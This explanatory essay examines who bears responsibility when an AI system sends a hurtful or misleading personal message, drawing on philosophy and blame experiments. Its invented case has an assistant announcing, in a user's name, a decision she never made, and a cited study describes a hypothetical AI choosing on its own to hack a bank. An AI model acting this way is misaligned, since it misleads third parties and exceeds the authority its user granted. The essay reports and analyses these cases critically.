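# Who is responsible when an AI system produces a hurtful or misleading personal message

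## How an AI system comes to send a hurtful message, and who has a hand in it

When an AI system writes something that hurts or misleads its reader, the ethical and legal problem is who, if anyone, should explain it, take the blame or pay for the damage. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People talk to them as companions, use them to write apologies and condolences, and have recently begun to let them send messages without supervision.

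At least four parties can contribute to a hurtful message. The developer trains the model and decides what it should say and refuse. The deployer puts the model into a product, with its own instructions and safeguards. The user prompts the system or lets it act for them, and the recipient reads the result. One party can have two of these roles. For example, OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, and someone who confides in a chatbot is both user and recipient.

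Personal messages are a harder case than, say, a wrong tax figure, because much of the hurt depends on what the reader thinks the writer meant. "You are not welcome" hurts because it looks like somebody made a decision about the reader. When a model generated the words, nobody may have decided anything, but the reader still sees a purpose or an attitude in them. Most of the argument is about how much this apparent intent affects where people place blame, and whether it should.

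### Three situations

In the simplest case, the system writes to its own user. For example, a companion chatbot, built to sustain a personal relationship, might tell a lonely person something cruel, or something flattering but false. The user usually knows that a machine is writing and has some control over its tone, and can even ask it to be harsh. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a "roast". The model should generally comply, although it should avoid abuse by default.

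When an AI system helps one person write to another, researchers call it AI-mediated communication. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, adopt a definition that covers any program that changes, extends or writes a person's messages in pursuit of that person's aims. This includes everything from correcting a spelling to writing a whole letter of condolence. Smart replies fall in between, since the messaging app suggests ready-made answers but a person still chooses one and sends it with a single tap. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, report that smart replies already made up 10% of messages sent through Gmail by about 2018. They also note that with most of these tools, the sender knows that a machine supplied the words but the receiver does not.

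An AI agent, a system that acts with little step-by-step approval, can send a message as well as write it, including to a third person who never chose to deal with the agent. On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, search, draft and send texts through Apple's Messages app. By default the user approves each message and its recipients. But iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that the user can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat", which OpenAI warns removes the final review.

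### Dana's wedding

The discussion from here on uses an invented case. Dana is getting married, and she lets an assistant app answer her texts while she works. Her brother texts to ask whether he is welcome at the wedding. The assistant infers from an old quarrel in their text thread that he is not, and tells him so. Dana had never said this to the assistant or anyone else, and she does not see the reply before it goes out under her name. One company trained the model and another built the app.

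Most of this is already possible. The Messages plug-in can send texts to a pre-approved chat. Other ChatGPT tasks can start without a new prompt, for example when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, according to OpenAI's help pages. Dana's assistant combines these two features.

This case belongs with those involving AI agents, because no person chose the sentence or read it before it was sent. To her brother, it looks like an ordinary text from her.

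### How the sentence gets made

The work starts long before Dana installs anything. The developer trains a model on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then trains it further towards the conduct the company wants. OpenAI sets out that conduct in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision of 29 October 2026 should help models exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. The document also ranks the people who give instructions. In the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, the builders of applications direct their products inside those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. (OpenAI calls the builders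 "developers", which is confusing; they are deployers.)

The deployer then adds its own text, which the model receives before every conversation and users seldom see. This text may give the assistant a name, a persona and a tone. A seemingly harmless instruction such as "answer briefly and never leave a question open" could be a large part of the reason Dana's brother got the message he did.

Dana contributes to the message more by giving the app access to her texts than by what she writes in a prompt. Her texts put the quarrel into the model's input, including her brother's angry lines and her own, and the reply depends on all of it. The model has little other information to use. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or intent, or about the safeguards outside the conversation.

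Last comes sampling. For each possible next token the model computes a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that deployers can often choose. A low temperature makes the top-scoring token nearly certain to be drawn, while a higher one makes unlikely tokens more likely. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the message is complete. The same question can therefore get a gentle answer one time and a brutal one another time.

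This affects what anyone could have foreseen. Suppose that two in every hundred replies to the brother's question would turn him away. A tester who tries the question ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). An app that handles a hundred thousand such questions will send about two thousand of those replies, so the company can be practically certain that the harm will happen without knowing who will be harmed.

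Written rules reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The October Model Spec addresses a case close to Dana's, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI accepts that a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email, and wants the model to help with that reflection, but not to treat its forecast of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant that followed this rule would have told the brother that it did not know, or would have left the question for Dana. At least one developer has therefore foreseen this kind of mistake, but its models may still make it. The Spec describes target behaviour, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) observes that only use can show how closely the models keep to it. OpenAI gives several reasons why they can fall short: training lags behind revisions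 of the document, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

### Who can control, foresee and stop it

| Party | Can control | Can foresee | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, default behaviour, firm limits | Kinds of error and their rough frequency, but not the particular family | Whole classes of reply, by retraining or withdrawing a model; seldom a single text |
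| Deployer | Instructions, persona, access to data, approval steps | How its customers use the product and where that goes wrong | Any unreviewed message, by requiring approval; the whole feature, by switching it off |
| User | The request, the permissions, what the system may read | How these particular people will take it; less often what the system will write | The message, if they see it first; after pre-approval, only the next one |
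| Recipient | Their own side of the conversation | Almost nothing, if they do not know that a system is writing | Nothing before reading; afterwards they can ring the sender and check |

The last column depends heavily on product design. The strictest of OpenAI's permission settings for connected apps is "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change. In a workplace the choice may not be the user's, since an administrator can pick the setting for everyone, including one under which ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, according to OpenAI's guide for administrators. Shopping has stricter controls. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a wallet feature from November under which the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.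 So an agent needs a scan of Dana's face or fingerprint to buy a sweater, but it can text her brother under a permission she gave weeks earlier. There may be good reasons for the difference, since money is easy to steal and people don't want to scan their face for every routine text. Still, it shows that a deployer can require confirmation when it thinks the stakes warrant it.

Recipients have the weakest position in every column, and they did not agree to it. The person who installs the Messages plug-in must approve its access, but nobody else in the thread has to. Paul Walsh, a security expert interviewed in Sataua's (2026) *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, said his own contacts would "never be notified" if he switched it on. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* similarly complains that people cannot always tell whether someone in a chat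 has let a chatbot into it. OpenAI responds that the plug-in reads messages only when a user's request calls for it. That limits when the plug-in reads messages, but it does not let recipients such as Dana's brother know who is writing to them.

### False, cruel and kind

Messages can be hurtful or misleading in different ways, and some parties are better placed than others to prevent each kind.

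The text to Dana's brother is misleading because it presents as settled something Dana never said. Developers and deployers can test for this kind of error in bulk, because an assistant that announces decisions without being told to makes the same mistake regardless of the family.

Now suppose Dana really had struck her brother off the list. The same text would be accurate, but it might still be cruel to send it by phone in the middle of a working day, before she had found the nerve to tell him herself. Better accuracy would not prevent this kind of harm, and a message can cause it without harsh wording. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, having mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation. The model must leave the pregnancy out, even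 though mentioning it would be accurate and might explain the change of plan, because sharing that news is not up to the model.

A message can also hurt when every word in it is kind. "Dana loves you very much and will be thinking of you on the day" excludes the brother as firmly as the blunt version does, and a filter that looks for abusive language would let it through. Kind wording can also fail when the reader learns that an AI helped write it. Khadpe and colleagues distinguish a reader's judgment of a message from the judgment of its sender (a friend's typo-ridden text may be annoying and the friend still caring), and they find that readers take thanks and apologies as weaker evidence of a warm sender when a label discloses AI help. Dana knows far more about her brother than either company does, and if she saw the message, she could guess which gentle sentence would hurt him most.

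### Causing, blame, answering and liability

People who ask who was "responsible" for the brother's text may be asking several questions at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these questions using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causing the harm is the least demanding sense of responsibility. On the test they recommend, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that standard, the training, the app's instructions, Dana's permission and the old quarrel all caused the message, and so did the brother, by asking. Because the test counts even the injured party as a cause, it cannot settle who was at fault.

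For Porter and colleagues, a party deserves blame only if it was a cause, could practically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The brother is therefore not to blame. The app company seems open to blame if it knew that its assistant guessed at family decisions and let it send those guesses anyway. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it tested and what it told the app company. Dana's case is harder, because she knew about the quarrel and handed over the thread, but the app was meant to spare her from watching it. Porter and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human being takes the blame for a wider failure, and they hold that a role should demand only what its holder can practically do. Dana could not practically review every text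 while at work, but she could easily have left her brother's thread out of the arrangement, so she is not simply a scapegoat.

Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and to respond to the person harmed, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues tie the demand for reasons more closely to voluntary and informed action, which would excuse many people from giving any. The wider sense fits ordinary life better, because Dana owes her brother a phone call even if she is blameless. The app company may also owe him an explanation, since it probably has the only record of the model's instructions. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, treats responsibility as a relation, which means identifying whom each party is responsible to. Here that is Dana's brother, who has no account with either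 company.

The conditions for liability, a legal duty to compensate or pay a penalty, only partly match those for blame. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and a resulting harm of the kind the duty covers. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that such vicarious responsibility does not even require a causal contribution. Contract law would rarely help the brother, because contractual duties are owed almost entirely between the contracting parties, and only Dana accepted the app's terms of service.

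The assistant was a cause. Porter and colleagues say an AI system can have tasks, but cannot have duties or bear blame or liability. No legal system recognises it as a person, which rules out legal duties and liability, and it cannot choose not to act as it does, which in their view rules out moral duties and blame. That leaves the people and the companies. If none of them meets the conditions for blame either, the brother's case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues resist that conclusion. They argue that unless responsibility can disappear, it must trace back to some person or institution in the system's history.

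## Philosophical arguments about blame for words nobody meant

Porter and colleagues hold that responsibility for an AI system's output must trace back to some person or institution. The best-known argument to the contrary, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The maker is responsible for faults and the operator for use, and the operating manual marks the line between them. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

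Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built a sound learning program, but the program has since changed its own settings to suit the building. Nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay, and Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

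Applied to the text that Dana's brother received, the argument has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what produced it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. The assistant is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame.
3. No human being chose the sentence or could have foreseen it.

Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the sentence.

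Matthias asks for changes in moral practice and law. He does not think society can escape the problem by giving up such machines, because it needs them for tasks too complex for fixed programs.

### Does anyone need to foresee the exact words?

The first premise is close to the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for blame, and few philosophers would reject it outright, but it doesn't specify what the person has to control. Dana had complete control over whether the assistant could answer her brother, though none over the sentence itself. The second premise is also widely accepted, and the main challenge to it comes from work on machine speech, discussed below. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

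Matthias's reason for the third premise applies only partly to an app like Dana's. His lift keeps learning after the sale, whereas the model behind such an app usually stays fixed between updates. The app company, unlike the lift manufacturer, can therefore test the same model that will later answer the brother. But the replies still vary with the input, here a family's text thread, and with the random draw of each token. No one foresaw the words, because nobody can test every family's thread or, as Matthias points out for neural networks in general, work out a reply in advance from the network's internal settings.

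But people often deserve blame for things they did not foresee in detail. For example, a host who hands the microphone to a drunk uncle can expect an inappropriate joke, even without knowing what it will be.

Matthias addresses a reply of this kind in a footnote. He accepts that the behaviour of learning machines may be statistically predictable, but objects that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run near their best performance, does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. He is right that there is no guarantee, but blame does not require certainty. A driver who runs a red light will probably not hit anyone, but he is still to blame if he does.

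Philosophers have had the same argument about people. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains this as "tracing", in which someone who fails to meet a condition for responsibility at the time of the act is still responsible because he met it at some suitable earlier time. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objected that many cases that look suited to tracing violate the knowledge condition. In one of his examples, a teenager makes himself a jerk to become popular and years later, as a manager, lays people off with casual cruelty, which he could not have foreseen as a teenager.

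*Truth About Tracing*, a reply by John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, argues that Vargas's examples lack some of the features he needs. Fischer and Tognazzini think it is enough that the boy could foresee that a jerk would treat people badly, even if he could not foresee those particular employees.

Their answer suits AI messages well. The app company had earlier decided to allow unreviewed replies, and it could foresee that some would announce decisions nobody had made. Dana's case is closer to an oversight, since she probably never considered what would happen if her brother wrote. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* bases responsibility for such lapses on a past opportunity to avoid them. That opportunity requires a general awareness of the risk, but not a conscious decision to take it. Dana had that opportunity if she knew in a general way that the assistant improvised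 on sensitive subjects.

Foreseeing a kind of harm is still not enough for blame. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and postal services know that they will lose some letters. Blame also depends on whether the risk was unreasonable, given how large it was and what reducing it would have required. The app company's risk seems unreasonable. On the earlier assumption that two replies in every hundred would turn the brother away, the company would send thousands of these messages, and it could prevent most of them by asking users for one extra tap before the assistant answers a question like his.

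So the third premise is true of the exact words, but it shows only that nobody is to blame for choosing them. The company may still be to blame for an arrangement that made words of that kind likely. Matthias accepts something similar about a manufacturer that fails to warn its buyers, but he calls this "a different point". It is different for the brother in one respect, because he wants to know who decided that he was unwelcome, and learning that a product team accepted a 2% error rate does not help him much.

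### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They call the one he described the culpability gap and point out that it is older than AI. Large bureaucracies can spread a decision over so many people that each has a legitimate excuse. Culpability gaps worry them partly because blame gives people a reason to be careful, and partly because victims with no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

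Their other gaps concern duties that do not depend on fault. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other because an opaque system did part of the work, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when a government office cannot explain its conduct to citizens because of such a system, perhaps one written by a private contractor. An active responsibility gap opens when the people who design or use a system do not know they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

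Dana's family would notice the moral accountability gap most. Her brother asks why she said such a thing, and she can only tell him that her phone did it. That would be just as awkward if nobody were at fault. No public body is involved, so the public gap does not arise. The active gap may have arisen months earlier, if the app's designers tested it for speed and accuracy without considering how an unreviewed answer might affect someone who was not their customer.

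Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist" and are equally critical of the "deflationists", who think the gap is nothing new and not much of a problem. The most careful deflationists they discuss are Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would also accept blameless AI failures if engineers make failure as rare as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible.

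Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to the engineers, who may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect while the rest of society disagrees. They mention that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. The objection is probably even stronger for personal messages, because anyone can see that a collapsed bridge is a failure, but engineers have no special expertise in how to answer an estranged brother.

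Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems, including the people and institutions around them, so that at least one person in the chain understands the system's limits and can be a legitimate target of blame. On their view, a military commander could be culpable for civilian deaths if he deploys a weapon he knows to be unpredictable, and so could a car executive who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but in these cases knowing about it and going ahead is part of the reason for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about technology developers, who have less power over managerial decisions. In Dana's case, this would make the app company's managers clearer targets of blame than its programmers.

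### Novels, video games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) also hold companies responsible, but they argue by comparing chatbots with fiction. Their title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel whose publication was followed by reports of suicides among young men. They rely on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe, supported by objects he calls props. When children play doctor, a cup can serve as a stethoscope, and the text of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it true in the story that its hero has epilepsy.

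On this account, a chatbot's output is also a prop, but one that responds to the user. Voinea and colleagues describe a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. The theory explains how people can be moved by words nobody meant without being deluded.

The next point of comparison is how much the maker of each kind of fiction can control. Novelists decide every word before publication but can do very little afterwards (Goethe could at most have issued a revised edition). Game developers share control with their players, but they can watch how people play and update the game. Riot Games, for example, monitored abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends* and built automatic systems to deal with it. Chatbot companies have even less control over the content because each user helps to write it,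 which might seem to make the companies less responsible.

Voinea and colleagues adopt a minimal standard, under which someone is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. Chatbot companies can monitor conversations in real time, notice recurring harms and change the product while people are using it. After chatbots on the companion app Replika sexually harassed users, the company cut back their erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues admit that some harms will be unpredictable, but they think that foreseeing the general category is enough to make a company responsible.

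One worry is that if responsibility increases with monitoring, companies can reduce theirs by monitoring less. Voinea and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some harms are foreseeable from the design alone. A chatbot that writes "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" will tend to make users attached to it whether or not anyone reads the logs.

A more serious objection is that many users do not treat the exchange as fiction. The evidence for make-believe comes largely from people who told journalists or researchers that they knew they were pretending, and such people may be more reflective than most. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend is angry with them wants a true answer rather than a story. Voinea and colleagues themselves call chatbots "leaky" fiction, because the interface looks like an ordinary messaging app, the chatbot remembers earlier conversations,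 and little marks where the story stops. They expect children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles to be especially likely to confuse the fiction with reality. On Walton's account, participants in a game of make-believe must regard themselves as subject to its rules. A user who has lost track of the pretence, or who never started pretending, does not meet that condition.

This objection weakens the comparison more than it weakens the verdict. A company's ability to foresee harm and change its product does not depend on whether users are pretending, and the company seems more at fault if users mistake the chatbot for someone who cares about them. The objection does undermine any defence based on notices such as Character.AI's "everything Characters say is made up", since a notice does little for a user who no longer takes it seriously.

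Dana's brother thinks he is reading a text from his sister, not playing a game, so the fiction comparison does not extend to messages that an AI system sends in someone else's name. The argument from continuing control still applies, because if other families had already complained about invented decisions, the app company could have switched off unreviewed replies before he asked his question.

### Less credit but the same blame

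*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on the user. Carelessness is enough for blame, so someone who passes on a harmful generated text without checking it can be at fault even if producing it took no effort. Credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice, so the same person can deserve little praise when the tool writes something good. The paper mainly discusses essays, research articles and disinformation, but the principle is general.

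If the assistant had sent Dana's brother a graceful note that ended their quarrel, Dana could hardly take credit for it. On this view, she is to blame for the text he actually got only if she was reckless or negligent.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that people vet generated text before they use it. This works for someone who pastes a paragraph into an email, but Dana installed the app so that she would not have to vet her texts. If she was negligent, it must have been in letting the app run unchecked on this particular thread. Whether people actually assign credit and blame this way is a question for experiments.

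### What is left to resent

So far the question has been who was at fault. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), approaches blame through the emotions involved in it. He was asking whether blame makes sense if earlier causes determine everything people do, and he began from how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. A man who treads on someone's hand by accident may cause as much pain as one who does it out of contempt, but the injured person will resent the contempt in a way that they will not resent the accident. Strawson sees resentment as a response to another person's ill will or disregard towards us, just as gratitude is a response to good will.

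This account also explains why excuses work. Pamela Hieronymi's book on the essay, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, lists things we might learn about someone who seemed to mean us harm. They may not have known what they were doing, somebody may have threatened their life, or somebody may have pushed them, in which case the movement showed no will of theirs at all. Her "imperfect slogan" for these cases is that "the will was not ill".

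Such excuses remove resentment over one act, but we still treat the person as someone we could resent for other acts. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this with the "objective stance", which people take towards very young children or people with a severe mental illness. We try to manage or treat them instead of resenting them, because we do not think their actions show a lack of good will. The notes add that we sometimes take both attitudes towards the same person.

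The objective stance seems right towards the assistant. The brother can distrust it, block it or report the fault, but it has no attitude towards him that he could resent. Learning that Dana didn't write the text is like learning that somebody pushed her, because the text showed nothing of her will. He may still feel hurt, because he spent an afternoon believing that his sister had cut him off. He may also suspect that the assistant guessed correctly, since it guessed from things she had written. But if she tells him that he is welcome and he believes her, he has no reason left to resent the sentence.

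He might still resent that she let a machine answer him. Disregard does not require hostility, so carelessness about who answers one's family could count.

In Dana's defence, people delegated their correspondence long before AI. Executives have secretaries, shops sell printed sympathy cards, and one spouse often accepts an invitation for both. Dana handed over all her texts, not just her brother's, so that she could work. That does not imply that he matters less to her than anyone else.

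The case against Dana depends on what her brother asked. If he had wanted to know when the ceremony starts, anyone with the schedule could have told him. But he asked "Am I welcome?", which only Dana could decide, and until she did, the assistant had no answer to pass on. Apologies and condolences are similar, because part of their value is that the sender has thought about the recipient. So delegation seems to show disregard when the sender knows, or should know, that a message of this kind is coming and lets the machine handle it anyway. By that test, Dana did little wrong if her brother had been silent for years, but much worse if he had written the week before to say he needed to ask her something important.

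This also helps explain the asymmetry between credit and blame. Gratitude responds to good will that somebody actually had, while resentment needs only the absence of regard that was due. So a message Dana never saw can show too little regard for her brother, but not good will toward him.

The app company could show disregard too. Philosophers disagree about whether a company has attitudes of its own, but its managers do. They may have known roughly how often the assistant invents decisions and accepted this because the people who would be hurt were not customers.

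### Can a machine assert, lie or insult?

Another approach is to ask whether anyone said anything to the brother at all. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the content of an utterance from the act a speaker performs with it, such as promising, threatening or refusing. "You are not welcome" clearly has a meaning, but it is less clear whether it was a refusal and, if so, who was refusing.

In 1973 Bernard Williams argued that a machine could not make real assertions, because assertion requires the ability to be insincere, which means deciding to say something that may not reflect what one believes. In his view, a machine whose output fails to match its internal state has merely broken down.

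Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, thinks that machines are capable of a weaker kind of insincerity. If a coffee chain paid the engineers of a car navigation system to send drivers past its shops and call this the fastest route, the directions would be insincere in the sense that they deliberately violate a norm such systems are supposed to meet, although the purpose would be the designers'. By this standard, Dana's assistant was insincere only if someone intentionally built it to misreport her decisions. An instruction to "never leave a question open" comes close to that if the company knew the assistant would obey it by making things up.

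Nickel also divides authorship into supplying the words, which a system can do, and taking responsibility for what those words do, which a person or company must do. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa picks the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but any question about why they bought flour should go to Bart. Nickel calls this "proxy speech", and he finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. He warns that the person or company using a proxy may try to use it to avoid responsibility. For example, an airline could claim that it is not bound by an outdated fare because its ticketing system offered the fare without the company intending it.

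A proxy can also exceed its instructions. If Lisa came home with a puppy, Bart would have to sort things out with the shop, but he would not have decided to buy a dog. Similarly, Dana authorised the assistant to answer her texts, but she probably had in mind only questions about times and places. Only she could withdraw the invitation, and she did not, so it still stands. But people reasonably treat a text from Dana's number as hers until she corrects it, so she should retract the text as well as explain it.

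Other philosophers doubt that there was any assertion to retract. Löhr quotes several of them in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. René van Woudenberg, Chris Ranalli and Daniel Bracker deny that ChatGPT can assert anything, because it cannot take responsibility for the truth of its output. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that losing credibility is a sanction for people who say false things because it is bad for them, but nothing is good or bad for a system without interests. If lying is a kind of assertion, then on these views the assistant cannot lie either. It is less clear whether the assistant can insult someone. Words can be demeaning because of their ordinary meaning, so a reader may reasonably feel insulted, but that feeling is not evidence that anyone held him in contempt.

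Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for more sophisticated chatbots. Assertions and promises create obligations to a particular person, and he argues that sometimes no human has taken on that obligation. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home and fails to turn on the oven at six. Amazon would have to answer for racist remarks or a wrong delivery, but Löhr thinks it would not have to answer for the oven, because the device works as advertised and still needs to learn. He calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap". In his view, either chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or we must broaden the concept of responsibility to include them, which he prefers.

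His argument has two weak points. First, a newspaper that prints a false statement owes its readers a correction even if no editor could have known better, so Amazon might owe one too. Second, people need words like "promise" to describe chatbots, but that does not make the words literally true, just as a thermometer does not literally tell anyone the temperature. It is also unclear what the brother would gain if the assistant were responsible, since it could generate an apology in seconds and he still would not know whether to come to the wedding.

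### Where the verdicts on Dana's text differ

The disagreement about the app company is partly about what to blame it for. The company could be blameless for the sentence itself, as Matthias's argument implies, and still be responsible for failing to prevent a foreseeable kind of harm, as Voinea and colleagues' standard implies. The developer is harder to judge without knowing what its tests showed and whether it warned the app company.

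The views differ more sharply about Dana. Suppose she tested the app carefully but gave it her brother's thread because she could not be bothered with him. Under a negligence standard, she did little wrong, but on Strawson's account her brother would have good reason to resent her. The reverse would hold if she was devoted to him but never thought to check the settings.

These views also differ on what she should do next. On Nickel's view, she should retract a statement that went out in her name. If the assistant asserted nothing, she only has to explain a malfunction. On Löhr's view, part of the obligation may belong to the assistant. But her brother asked about her decision, so on any of these views only she can answer him.

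## Experiments on how apparent intent shapes blame

Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame when an AI system does harm, as distinct from the philosophical question of who deserves blame for a text like the one Dana's brother received. They mostly use vignettes, short invented stories followed by questions. Different participants read different versions of a story, such as one where a person makes a decision and one where an AI does, and rate how much blame each party deserves. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the story is probably the reason.

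People may blame a machine that does not deserve it. This still matters because a company can avoid criticism more easily if its customers are angry with the chatbot.

### Why seeming intent should matter

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe describe blame as the result of a series of questions. People notice that something bad has happened, ask who caused it, and ask whether that person did it on purpose. If so, they consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person should and could have prevented the harm.

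When Dana's brother first reads the text, he assumes she sent it on purpose, since it came from her number and nobody types "you are not welcome" by accident. He starts to wonder about her reasons. Once he learns that an assistant wrote it, he has to reconsider whether the message was intentional. If he thinks the assistant decided to turn him away, he can blame it much as he would blame a person. If he thinks software cannot decide anything, he will ask whether Dana or the app company should have prevented the message.

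Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to a person or thing. Psychologists usually divide it into two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think, plan and make decisions, and experience, the capacity to feel. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo notes that people tend to credit AI systems with some agency but no feelings. Agency is the more obvious condition for blame, since a thing that cannot plan cannot intend harm. Joo argues that experience matters too, because a being without feelings may not grasp how its behaviour affects others. This seems especially relevant to messages that hurt without using rude words.

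### Who chose to do the harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided for itself. In their story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank and causes millions of dollars in losses, after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

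- Henry tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank, so he chooses both the goal and the means.
- Henry asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank.
- Henry only mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides both to seek money and to steal it.

Participants rated how much Henry and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. In a follow-up, another 160 people read versions with the roles reversed, so that the AI gave an instruction and Henry did the hacking.

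| Who did what | Mean blame for the AI | Mean blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Henry ordered the hacking, the AI did it | 47 | 87 |
| Henry asked for money, the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI ordered the hacking, Henry did it | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asked for money, Henry chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

When the AI rather than Henry chose the crime, Henry's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. Participants seem to have cared much more about who decided on the harmful act than about who wanted the money.

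The reversed versions suggest that people still hold humans to a stricter standard. Participants gave Henry a rating of 94 for deciding to hack after a vague request, and the AI 74 for the same decision. The vague request also counted more against a human (50) than against an AI (26).

Henry's rating of 49 in the version where he only mentions his campaign is surprisingly high, since he asks for nothing. Participants may have distrusted a man with political ambitions, or they may have chosen the middle of the scale when they were unsure. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than any single rating.

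By analogy, most people would probably blame the assistant more than Dana. She asked it to answer her texts, much as Henry asked for money, and it chose what to say. But the comparison is imperfect because Henry is described as "a malicious user" when he orders the hacking, and only the AI breaks the law when it chooses to hack. Blame might depend on who broke a rule rather than who made the choice. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people on automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed those who had broken a norm more than those who had kept to it, and the difference was similar for people and machines.

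Rule-breaking can't be the whole explanation, though. When Henry ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, both broke the law, but participants still gave Henry about 40 points more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse.

The narrator of the stories also says that the AI "took the initiative", whereas a real reader has to guess whether it did. Dana's brother has only the text, and even after he hears about the assistant, he may suspect that Dana told it to turn him away. He would then judge her the way participants judged Henry when he ordered the crime.

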